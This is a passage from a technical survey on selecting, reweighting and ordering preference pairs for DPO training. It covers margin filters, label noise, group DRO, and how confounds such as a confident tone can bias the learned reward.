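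Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a low margin from either scorer moves a pair far down the ranking. The formula assumes the scorers err independently. If both reward a confident tone, the formula counts the same bias twice. The weak correlation between the two margins suggests that any bias they share in UltraFeedback is limited.

Deng and colleagues compared selection rules by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs at a time. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a reference.

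| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Dialogues (hh-rlhf) | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
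| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Largest combined margins | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Neither margin is reliable alone. Pairs with the largest implicit margins did much worse than random pairs on summaries, and pairs with the largest external margins did no better than random on dialogues. Pairs with margins near zero always did somewhat worse than random, and those with the most negative margins did worse still. The model learned the most negative pairs as quickly as the most positive ones, so a fast drop in training loss does not show that the labels are good. Deng and colleagues ran each experiment once, but many of these gaps are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

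In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues separate difficulty from the scorer's mistakes by assuming an oracle, a reward model that is correct by definition. Training on easier pairs gave consistently better results than training on harder ones in reward modelling, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning, particularly for smaller models. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset. The advantage of easier pairs persisted when the reward estimates were noisy.

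An oracle measures only the intended property, as in the earlier case, so these results may not hold for a scorer that consistently overrates confident answers.

### Keeping the pairs that the scorer gets wrong

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They compute implicit margins from a Llama 3 model before and after preference training, then keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They describe these as boundary cases, in which the two responses have nearly equal implicit rewards. But they rank by signed margin, so they first select pairs in which the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. If at least 10% of all pairs are like this, they keep no others.

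Qi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that DPO's gradient gives more weight to pairs with lower implicit margins. But those weights depend on the margins of the model in training, and they use the selected pairs to train a different model, which starts by weighting every pair equally. The argument therefore holds only if the same pairs are difficult for both models. Some evidence suggests they are, since three different scorers selected about equally useful data, and Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation between the implicit margins of two Llama models of different sizes.

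Qi and colleagues trained reward models on a tenth of each of four datasets and tested them on RewardBench. Models trained on the lowest-margin pairs outscored those trained on random pairs for all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points, and for one dataset they also outscored the model trained on the full data. When the same selections were used for DPO, the advantage over random pairs was only 0.9 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size in any one comparison, though the direction was the same for all four datasets.

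On three of the four datasets, the largest RewardBench gain over random selection was on the harder chat questions, where it reached 13.6 points, while accuracy on reasoning questions barely rose or fell. Training on counterexample pairs should produce this pattern if the harder chat questions are hard because the worse answer looks better.

The two studies report conflicting results on UltraFeedback. Deng and colleagues found that training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins did much worse than training on random pairs (37.0% against 82.9%), while Qi and colleagues found that such pairs helped slightly.

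The difference between the scorers may explain this. Deng and colleagues used a small model just trained on the same dataset, so its negative margins identify labels that go against the dataset's general pattern, many of which may be mistakes. Qi and colleagues used a finished chat model whose own preference training could bias it towards giving a low margin to a correctly labelled pair. Their lowest-margin pairs may therefore include more correctly labelled counterexamples, which would also make their results consistent with those from an oracle.

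This is still a conjecture, because neither study counted the wrong labels among its negative pairs. The studies also trained different models on different numbers of pairs, and Deng and colleagues discarded the pairs with the most extreme margins before selecting from the rest.

### Large margins that stop short of the extremes

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, controlled the margin by constructing pairs instead of filtering them. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled 200 responses from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. The scores were roughly normally distributed. They kept the best and worst responses, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven responses can be paired in 21 ways, and they trained a separate model on the dataset built from each pairing. Every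 dataset used the same prompts, whereas filtering also changes which prompts remain.

The table gives the length-controlled win rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval for most of the pairings. These rates estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. The model started at 23.8%.

| Rejected response | Chosen: mean | Chosen: +1 SD | Chosen: +2 SD | Chosen: best of 200 |
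|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 37.7% | 39.2% | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| −2 SD | 38.8% | 44.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| −1 SD | 31.3% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 47.8% |
| Mean | – | 36.0% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| +1 SD | – | – | 34.6% | 38.1% |

The best result came from a margin of four standard deviations, although this is sometimes read as support for middling margins. The usual method, taking the best and worst of five samples, gives an average margin of only about 2.3 standard deviations when scores are normally distributed. Small margins did badly, but extreme ones also hurt. With the best response as the chosen one, rejecting the worst of 200 responses instead of one at −2 SD lowered performance by five points for one model and by 0.7 to 3.7 points for the other three.

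The quality of the chosen response matters here as well as the margin. Three of the pairings have the same margin of two standard deviations, but their scores rose with the quality of the chosen response, from 38.8% to 43.7% to 47.8%. A filter that keeps large margins will usually also raise the average score of the chosen responses, so experiments that only filter can't separate the effect of larger margins from the effect of better chosen responses.

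Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop at the extremes to overfitting. Training on pairs of the best and worst responses produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss they tracked, but not the best model. With 200 samples per prompt, the best and worst scores are about 5.5 standard deviations apart, so the model soon separates them and has little left to learn. Another possible cause is that the reward model's mistakes are largest at the extremes. A confound could then account for much of the gap between the best and worst responses. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this, but they found the same pattern with 400 samples per prompt.

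### Did the selected pairs differ in length or tone?

AlpacaEval can miss a confound that filtering has amplified. Its judge is a language model, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judges and reward models both favor lists and other exaggerated features. If the scorer and the judge both favor a confident tone, filtering by the scorer's margins can raise the win rate by making the model sound more confident. Length-controlled win rates correct for length, but not for tone or formatting.

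Deng and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on 6,000 selected pairs, about a tenth of the data, and report win rates with and without a correction for length. In four settings, these models had raw win rates 3.6 to 4.0 points higher than models trained on the full dataset. After the correction, the lead was between 1.4 and 2.2 points in three of the settings and 4.1 points in the fourth. Longer answers therefore probably explain some of the raw improvement in those three settings.

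Other models don't show the same pattern. For a Mistral model, the correction raised the lead from 1.8 points to 8.0. When Deng and colleagues repeated the selection over three rounds of training on new responses, the final answers were 3% to 6% shorter than those of models trained without selection. Their filter doesn't seem to make answers consistently longer or shorter.

Qi and colleagues found that chosen responses in the Skywork dataset average 2,057 tokens and rejected ones 2,337. In the selected tenth, the averages are 2,198 and 2,506, so both are about 7% longer and the gap between them grows from 280 tokens to 308.

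The extra length may arise because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can vary more in a long response. If the tokens' contributions were independent and equally variable, the reward for a response four times as long would have twice the standard deviation. Long pairs would then be overrepresented among both the largest margins and the most negative ones. Dividing each reward by the response's length removes some of this effect, but it lowered the RewardBench score from 75.9% to 74.2%.

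Qi and colleagues also trained a reward model on the longest tenth of the pairs. It scored 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for their own selection, so choosing long pairs produced a little over a quarter of the gain. But this control selects pairs with a lot of text, whereas a length confound depends on whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. Qi and colleagues don't report how often it was.

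Deng, Qi, Xiao and their colleagues also do not report how often the chosen response in the selected pairs sounds more confident than the rejected one, so their results do not show whether selection amplified a preference for confidence.

### Dividing the margin by the distance between the responses

Huang and Goyal try to correct the margin for unwanted differences without naming them. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) divides the reward margin by a measure of how much the two responses differ overall:

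$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(m_{\text{ex}}) - 0.5}{e + d + 1}.$$

Here $e$ is the edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $d$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator has the same sign as the margin and levels off below 0.5. A pair scores well if the reward model rates the preferred response much higher than the other and the two texts differ little.

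They built datasets in 13 ways, trained models on them and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the model's improvement in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59. It was 0.43 for the reward margin alone, and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. On two other benchmarks, the correlations with DCRM were 0.49 and 0.20. Some of the datasets were built by maximising DCRM or parts of it, so the datasets are not independent samples, and the difference between 0.59 and 0.43 is uncertain.

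Huang and Goyal tested DCRM more directly by using it to choose pairs. They sampled several responses per prompt from each of two models and picked one from each model to maximise either the reward margin or DCRM. The table shows length-controlled win rates after training.

| Model trained | Before reselection | Largest reward margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
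| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.0% | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 22.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% |

The pairs chosen by DCRM had smaller reward margins on average than those chosen by margin alone, yet they produced better models in all three cases. The margin is still essential, though. When Huang and Goyal chose pairs from Llama 2's own responses using only small distance, the win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% using the full DCRM formula.

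They also checked whether the selected pairs contained a higher proportion of desired differences, meaning those that were relevant to quality and favoured the chosen response. They had GPT-4o-mini pick the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs from a list that included truthfulness, helpfulness, tone and certainty. For the two-model pairs used to train Llama 2, the proportion of desired differences rose only slightly, from 39.9% to 42.8%. Most of the prominent differences were still irrelevant to quality or favoured the rejected response.

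DCRM should work best against confounds that take up a lot of text, such as padding or a different way of organising an answer. It could favour pairs whose confound is a short phrase. Suppose two responses give the same correct answer, but one opens with "I'm not certain, but" and the reward model scores it two points lower. With an edit distance of 5 and a log-probability difference of 4, the pair's DCRM is $0.381/10 = 0.038$. In another pair, an honest account of a failed task scores four points higher than a false report of success, but the edit distance is 150 and the log-probability difference is 29, so the DCRM is $0.482/180 = 0.0027$. The first pair's DCRM is 14 times higher, even though its reward margin is half as large.

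### An experiment that measured calibration

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) filtered pairs by margin and then measured the trained model's calibration. They studied whether a model can learn from wrong answers alone. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11. Their four tasks were finding shortest paths, solving factual puzzles, answering commonsense questions and writing short biographies.

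They had GPT-4o label pairs of wrong answers in two ways. In the first, it compared the two answers directly, and they dropped the pair if reversing the order changed the verdict. In the second, it scored each answer from 0 to 5, and they kept only the 50% or 10% of pairs with the largest score differences.

Stricter filtering gave more accurate labels. GPT-4o's scores identified the less wrong answer in 64.1% of pairs in the top half by margin and 70.9% in the top tenth, compared with 62.4% for direct comparison. Always choosing the longer answer was right less than half the time, so length was not a useful clue to the correct label, although GPT-4o's scores could still have a length bias.

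Yao and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs of each kind. The answers came either from Llama itself or from a mixture of three models. The table averages the results over the four tasks. Expected calibration error (ECE) here compares accuracy with the probability the model assigns to its answer, not with a confidence it states in words.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy, own answers | ECE, own answers | Accuracy, mixed answers | ECE, mixed answers |
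|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 0.378 | 34.8% | 0.378 |
| Direct comparison | 38.9% | 0.285 | 38.5% | 0.331 |
| Scores, top half of margins | 37.6% | 0.355 | 38.6% | 0.338 |
| Scores, top tenth of margins | 40.8% | 0.369 | 41.9% | 0.355 |
| Ranking based on the right answer | 38.9% | 0.345 | 39.8% | 0.300 |

The strictest filter produced the most accurate models but improved calibration the least, so a developer who chose among these datasets by accuracy alone would have picked the worst one for calibration. On the factual puzzles, training on Llama's own answers with this filter raised the calibration error from 0.235 to 0.315, while direct comparison lowered it to 0.096.

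Yao and colleagues suggest that a margin filter removes pairs in which the two answers are about equally wrong, and that a model needs such close distinctions to become well calibrated. Label noise is an unlikely explanation, because the strictest filter had the most accurate labels of the three GPT-4o methods.

The evidence for this is limited. Direct comparison and scoring differ in more than whether they use a margin, and direct comparison's check for consistent verdicts probably removes some close cases too. Comparing the top half with the top tenth better isolates the effect of the margin. In that comparison, stricter filtering increased calibration error in four of the eight combinations of task and answer source and reduced it in the other four. Each task had only about 40 to 60 test questions.

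Yao and colleagues didn't measure the tone of the selected pairs either. GPT-4o marked down hedged answers in the earlier test with reference answers. If it did the same when scoring these pairs, it could have filled the top tenth with pairs in which the less wrong answer also sounded more certain. To separate the effect of tone from the effect of losing close distinctions, they could rewrite both answers in the same tone before scoring them, then filter by the new margins and train again.

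## Giving some pairs more weight than others

A filter gives every pair a weight of one or zero, while reweighting allows other values. Two pairs are enough to compare the main methods, both correctly labeled with the honest response as the chosen one. In the easy pair, the honest response also sounds more confident than the rejected one. In the counterexample, the honest response hedges and the rejected one sounds more confident. Suppose that partway through training, honesty adds 0.5 to the model's implicit reward and a confident tone adds 2. The implicit margin is 2.5 for the easy pair and −1.5 for the counterexample.

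### The weight inside DPO

DPO's gradient weights a pair with implicit margin $m$ by $\sigma(-m)$. The easy pair gets a weight of 0.08 and the counterexample gets 0.82, about 11 times as much. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate if training omits this weight.

Suppose a tenth of the pairs are counterexamples and the rest are easy. At the start, all pairs have equal weight, so the easy pairs together push the model towards a confident tone nine times as hard as the counterexamples push it away. At the later margins, the easy pairs' total push is 0.9 × 0.08, or about 0.07, against 0.08 from the counterexamples, so training has begun to reduce the model's reliance on tone. Both kinds of pair still push the model towards honesty.

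DPO's own weighting therefore counteracts a confound only after the model has learned it, and only if the data contains counterexamples. If the chosen response has the favoured tone in every pair, all the weights shrink together and no pair corrects the model's reliance on tone.

### Weights that grow with an external margin

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for honesty and 3 for a confident tone. The external margin $m_{\text{ex}}$ is then 4 for the easy pair and −2 for the counterexample. If a developer multiplies each pair's loss by $\sigma(m_{\text{ex}})$, the multipliers are 0.98 and 0.12. DPO's own weighting gives the counterexample 11 times the weight of the easy pair, and these multipliers reduce that to about 1.3 times.

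This can create a bias in balanced data. If tone favours the chosen response in half the pairs, the multiplier gives those pairs 89% of the total weight. If tone were worth 0.5 points instead of 3, they would get 57%, and if the scorer ignored tone, they would get 50%. Weights that rise with an external margin amplify any confound the scorer rewards, especially a dominant one. Weights that fall with the margin, as in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, have the opposite effect.

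Some losses use the external margin as a target gap instead:

$$-\log\sigma(m_{\text{im}} - m_{\text{ex}}).$$

The pair's weight in the gradient becomes $\sigma(m_{\text{ex}} - m_{\text{im}})$, which is 0.82 for the easy pair and 0.38 for the counterexample. The easy pair gets more than twice the weight, even though the model already ranks it correctly and ranks the counterexample wrongly, because the target gap is 4 for the easy pair and −2 for the counterexample. A constant target gap, as in the DPO variant SimPO, doesn't cause this reversal. With a gap of 1, the weights are 0.18 for the easy pair and 0.92 for the counterexample.

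A margin term can favour the confound even without an external scorer. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, add a penalty to the DPO loss for pairs whose margin $\delta$ under the model in training is below the median $\tilde\delta$:

$$\lambda\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\tilde\delta - \delta}{\alpha}\right).$$

The counterexamples get little extra push from this, even though they are furthest below the median, because the sigmoid is steepest at the median and flat far from it. In the example the median is 2.5, and with $\alpha = 1$ the extra push on an easy pair is 14 times as strong as on a counterexample. With $\alpha = 4$ it is only 1.3 times as strong. Ru and colleagues report that their full method, which also filters pairs and rearranges batches, raised win rates by an average of 5.2%, or 3.4% after a correction for length. Longer answers may therefore explain part of the gain.

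Another approach is to adapt $\beta$. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, describe an earlier method, β-DPO, that sets it for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0,$$

where $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin and $M_0$ a running average. Take $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $M_0 = 2.1$, the average margin when a tenth of the pairs are counterexamples. A batch of easy pairs gets a $\beta$ of 0.12, while a batch that is half counterexamples gets 0.02. Since the gradient is also proportional to $\beta$, a counterexample in the mixed batch now pulls only twice as hard as an easy pair in the other batch. The long-run effect is less clear, because a lower $\beta$ also lets the model move further from the reference before the pull fades.

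### Training twice

Other methods, developed for classifiers, give more weight to examples that a model gets wrong. One of the simplest is *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). It trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples that the model misclassifies. It then trains a second model on the same data, with each of those examples repeated several times. If the first model relies on a shortcut, its mistakes should mostly be examples where the shortcut fails.

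In the Waterbirds dataset of bird photographs, the hardest group was waterbirds on land. The first model misclassified 87.5% of them, and they made up 19.1% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training data. Replacing each photograph the method repeated with another from the same group lowered accuracy on the worst group only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the choice of photographs within a group hardly mattered.

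The timing of the list of mistakes mattered more, because a first model trained for too long can memorise the exceptions and leave few mistakes to list. When Liu and colleagues updated the list every 10 epochs while training the second model, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%. DPO reweights pairs at every step, so it may correct a shortcut less reliably than a fixed list would, though nobody has tested this on preference pairs.

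For preference data, a developer could train briefly with DPO, list the pairs with negative implicit margins, and repeat those pairs in a second run that starts from the original model. That list would include the counterexample from the running example. The method works against a confound if the first model has learned it and the labels are accurate.

### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, requires the developer to name the groups in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the highest average loss in any group:

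$$\min_\theta \max_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\big].$$

Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it takes an example, multiplies its group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the model with the example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight.

With preference pairs, the groups could be the pairs in which tone favours the chosen response and those in which it favours the rejected one. In the running example, the losses are 0.08 for easy pairs and 1.70 for counterexamples. If both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the counterexamples' weight rises to 0.84 after ten updates to each group's weight at these losses. As the model improves on the counterexamples, their weight stops rising.

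This works only if the model can't fit every training example. Once it fits them all, no group has a high training loss to reduce. On the celebrity photographs in CelebA, with standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO reached nearly perfect training accuracy but only 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. A strong penalty on large weights raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, and stopping early raised it to 88.3%. Either change lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training.

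The table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets. The first three columns come from Liu and colleagues. The last three come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which gave every method the same number of tuning attempts.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Ordinary, retuned | Just Train Twice, retuned | Group DRO, retuned |
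|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.9% |

After retuning, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1%, barely more than the 73.5% of ordinary training. Most of its original advantage disappeared because ordinary training did much better than before. Group DRO kept a lead at 80.5%, but discarding examples until all groups were the same size reached 78.8% and trained much faster. Later, *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) reported that ordinary training followed by an adjustment is competitive with group DRO.

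Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that group DRO can also overfit small groups. Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels for the training data, but it needs them in the validation set to choose its settings, so the developer still has to know the confound at some stage. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

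### Counterexamples and wrong labels look alike

A model that has learned to prefer a confident tone will give a negative margin to a correctly labelled pair whose chosen response hedges. It will also give a negative margin to a pair whose annotator mistakenly rejected an honest response that sounds confident. Ru and colleagues drop pairs whose margin is negative before training and falls further after a trial run, because they consider these pairs noisy. Just Train Twice would give many of the same pairs extra weight.

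Which treatment is better depends on how common each kind is. Suppose tone favours the less honest response in a share $\kappa$ of pairs, and annotators reverse a share $\eta$ of labels at random. Among the pairs whose chosen response sounds less confident, the correctly labelled ones make up $\kappa(1-\eta)$ of the data and the mislabelled ones $(1-\kappa)\eta$. The correct pairs push the model towards honesty and the mislabelled ones push it away, so their net push is proportional to

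$$\kappa(1-\eta) - (1-\kappa)\eta = \kappa - \eta.$$

Giving apparent counterexamples more weight helps the model learn honesty only if true counterexamples are more common than labelling errors. If both rates are 10%, half of the apparent counterexamples are mistakes. If 20% of labels are wrong, giving apparent counterexamples seven times the normal weight cancels the initial push towards honesty, although the model would still learn to avoid a confident tone.

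In a small group, label errors can quickly outnumber correct labels. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the land photographs labelled "waterbird" will include about 50 real waterbirds and 350 landbirds. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% with the original labels to 72.9% with 10% noise and 52.2% with 30%.

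Making the first model robust to noise doesn't solve the problem. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) that a robust model will correctly disagree with the wrong labels, which puts those examples on the list of mistakes. Their method instead replaces each label with the majority label among similar examples before looking for mistakes. This helps when label errors are spread evenly, but not when they are concentrated in the small groups. Jo and colleagues found that the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the error rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%. At 60%, most labels in these groups are wrong, so a majority vote among them will usually be wrong.

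*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) chooses which examples to upweight by the model's uncertainty, which doesn't depend on the recorded label. In the running example, the model is less sure when honesty and tone conflict (a margin of 1.5 in either direction) than when they agree (2.5), whichever response the annotator chose. Oh and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that the most uncertain examples are no more likely than average to be mislabelled, whereas high-loss examples are more likely to be. The difference would be hard to detect in a model that relied almost entirely on tone, because the model would be very confident in both cases.

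Jo and colleagues give a training example more weight if it resembles examples with the same label in a reference set, which they build from validation examples where the shortcut fails. The method doesn't use the model's errors. With 30% label noise, it kept worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 85.3%. But the reference set needs correct class and group labels, so for preference data someone would first have to collect and check a set of counterexample pairs.

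### Versions of DPO that model the noise

If a label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and the model's probability for the chosen response is $p = \sigma(m)$, the probability of seeing the recorded label is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, train on this probability and estimate a separate $\varepsilon$ for every pair. A pair's weight becomes

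$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon}\,(1-p).$$

They compare it with two earlier methods, cDPO and rDPO, which use one error rate $\varepsilon$ for all pairs. The cDPO method subtracts $\varepsilon$ from DPO's weight, and rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table applies these formulas to the running example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and also includes the loss with an external target gap. A negative weight pushes the model away from the recorded preference.

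| Method | Correct label, chosen sounds confident | Correct label, chosen hedges | Wrong label, chosen sounds confident | Wrong label, chosen hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| External target gap | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| cDPO | −0.12 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| rDPO | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.52 | 1.26 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Of these methods, only flipping-aware DPO gives the counterexample more weight than every other pair. The weight it gives a pair rises as the model's ranking of that pair gets worse, but falls again when the label is very unlikely under the model. This helps only while the confound is fairly weak, because the more the model relies on tone, the more the method discounts the pairs that could correct it. If tone contributed 4 points to the implicit reward instead of 2, the counterexample's weight would fall to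 0.08, whereas under DPO it would rise to 0.97.

The method also depends on good estimates of $\varepsilon$. Xu and colleagues estimate it from the responses' lengths, probabilities and implicit rewards. They use averages and absolute differences, so the estimate can't depend on which response is longer. If the estimate for a correctly labelled pair exceeds 0.5, the weight turns negative and the model learns the wrong preference.

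In the main test of flipping-aware DPO, a small model trained with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback ranked 68.2% of clean test pairs correctly with the original training labels, and 51.9% after the researchers flipped 40% of those labels. With flipping-aware DPO, the figures were 73.1% and 70.8%. But the researchers generated the flips with a logistic model of features such as length, and the method estimated them with another logistic model based on length. The experiment didn't test whether the method can tell a flipped label from a correct one that goes against a confound.

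### Adjusting for a known cause

Le and colleagues take a causal approach. They consider circumstances that affect both the prompt and the annotator's choice, such as whether the annotator had instructions to reward helpfulness or harmlessness. Their method adds each possible circumstance $u$ to the prompt in turn and averages the DPO loss over them:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log\sigma(m(x,u))\big].$$

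This removes the bias only if the developer has recorded every such circumstance. Also, the annotator made each choice under one set of instructions, but the loss applies that choice under all of them, which may teach the model to ignore the added text.

The gains were modest. Across three small models and two datasets, the share of test pairs ranked correctly was 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points higher than with DPO. Every reported score is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a sampling error of about three points per score.

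The method also does not address a preference for confidence. Tone is part of the response, so if annotators favour a confident tone under every set of instructions, averaging over the instructions leaves that preference in place. To weight pairs against it, a developer would have to measure the tone of both responses, and those measurements would be enough to define the groups for group DRO.

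## Training on easy pairs first

Unlike reweighting, which changes how much each pair counts, a curriculum changes the order in which the model sees the pairs, usually starting with those that have the largest margins. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, cites theoretical work showing that easy-first training speeds up learning, especially at the beginning. It also improves generalization when the task is hard, the network is small or the regularization is strong. But this approach depends on knowing which examples are easy, and a scorer may give a pair a large margin only because the confound favours the chosen response.

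### A curriculum for safety training

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* presents a method for DPO called Staged-Competence. Its training data are about 7,400 pairs in which a judge model found the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. The method has four steps:

1. The untrained model answers each prompt. A small text encoder turns that answer $\hat y$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ into vectors, and the pair's margin is $\cos(\hat y, y_w) - \cos(\hat y, y_l)$. A pair is easy if the model's own answer already resembles the safe response.
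2. The pairs are sorted from easy to hard and split into three equal buckets, one for each stage of training.
3. Within a stage, training draws at random from the easiest part of the bucket. That part grows with the square root of time, so half the bucket is available after a quarter of the stage.
4. After each stage, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

The experiment used three models whose built-in safety training had been removed. The table shows how often they gave harmful responses, averaged over three benchmarks that differ from the training data.

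| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| Sorted from easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Growing pool, one stage | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% |
| Three stages with new references | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Only the second row isolates the effect of order. Sorting helped all three models, though for Qwen the gain was small compared with the variation between training runs.

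The growing pool also changes how often the model sees each pair. A pair at rank $d$, where 0 is the easiest and 1 the hardest, becomes available after a fraction $d^2$ of the stage. Its expected number of draws, relative to the average, is

$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{d\tau}{\sqrt{\tau}} = 2(1-d).$$

The easiest tenth of the pairs gets 1.9 times the average number of draws, and the hardest tenth gets a tenth of the average. This is close to filtering for large margins. Updating the reference also lets the model move further from its starting point. None of the five methods updates the reference on randomly grouped pairs, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the order of the pairs.

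Staged-Competence didn't noticeably increase over-refusal. On XSTest, the refusal rate for harmless prompts that look harmful stayed at 1.1% or below, so the models probably hadn't learned to refuse based on trigger words. The harmful response rate fell most for kinds of harm that were rare in training, from 29.7% to 7.5%.

However, this margin measures something different from a reward model's margin. Before training, the models complied with most harmful requests, so the pairs that counted as easy may have been those whose chosen response offered safe help, and pairs with flat refusals may have come later. A reward model that favors apologies would put the flat refusals first.

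### How an easy stage can favour the confound

In the earlier example, the labels are correct and a confident tone varies three times as much as honesty in the scorer's margins. If a developer sorts these pairs from largest margin to smallest and splits them into thirds, honesty contributes 0.9 to the margin on average in the first third and tone contributes 3.2. Only about one pair in 200 in that third is a counterexample. In the last third, the averages are 0.7 for honesty and −3.2 for tone, and every pair is a counterexample.

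The first gradient steps follow the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses, so the model starts by learning mostly tone. Once it can separate the easy pairs by tone, DPO gives those pairs little weight, and honesty also stops improving. This is gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the gradient needed to learn another.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the chosen response in every easy pair scores 1 higher on honesty than the rejected one. If we measure training by the number of steps times the step size, honesty's weight reaches 2.2 after 10 units of training when the responses don't differ in tone. It reaches only 1.4 if the chosen response also scores 1 higher on tone, and 0.5 if it scores 3 higher, even though honesty predicts every label in all three cases.

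The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features leave little gradient for learning rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for wide networks trained with a penalty on large weights, that if two features are coupled in the data, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

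The same paper demonstrates the effect with a network that separates two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift made the classes separable by a straight line, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several common forms of regularisation helped. An easy first stage can create a similar situation by postponing the pairs that tone can't explain.

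The paper's remedy is spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs. Lim and colleagues found that this penalty could leave a shortcut dominant. In the two-dimensional example, it made the network use both coordinates. It wouldn't help in the easy-pair example, because every pair contains honesty and tone in the same proportion, so every gradient step also combines them in that proportion.

### When order makes no difference

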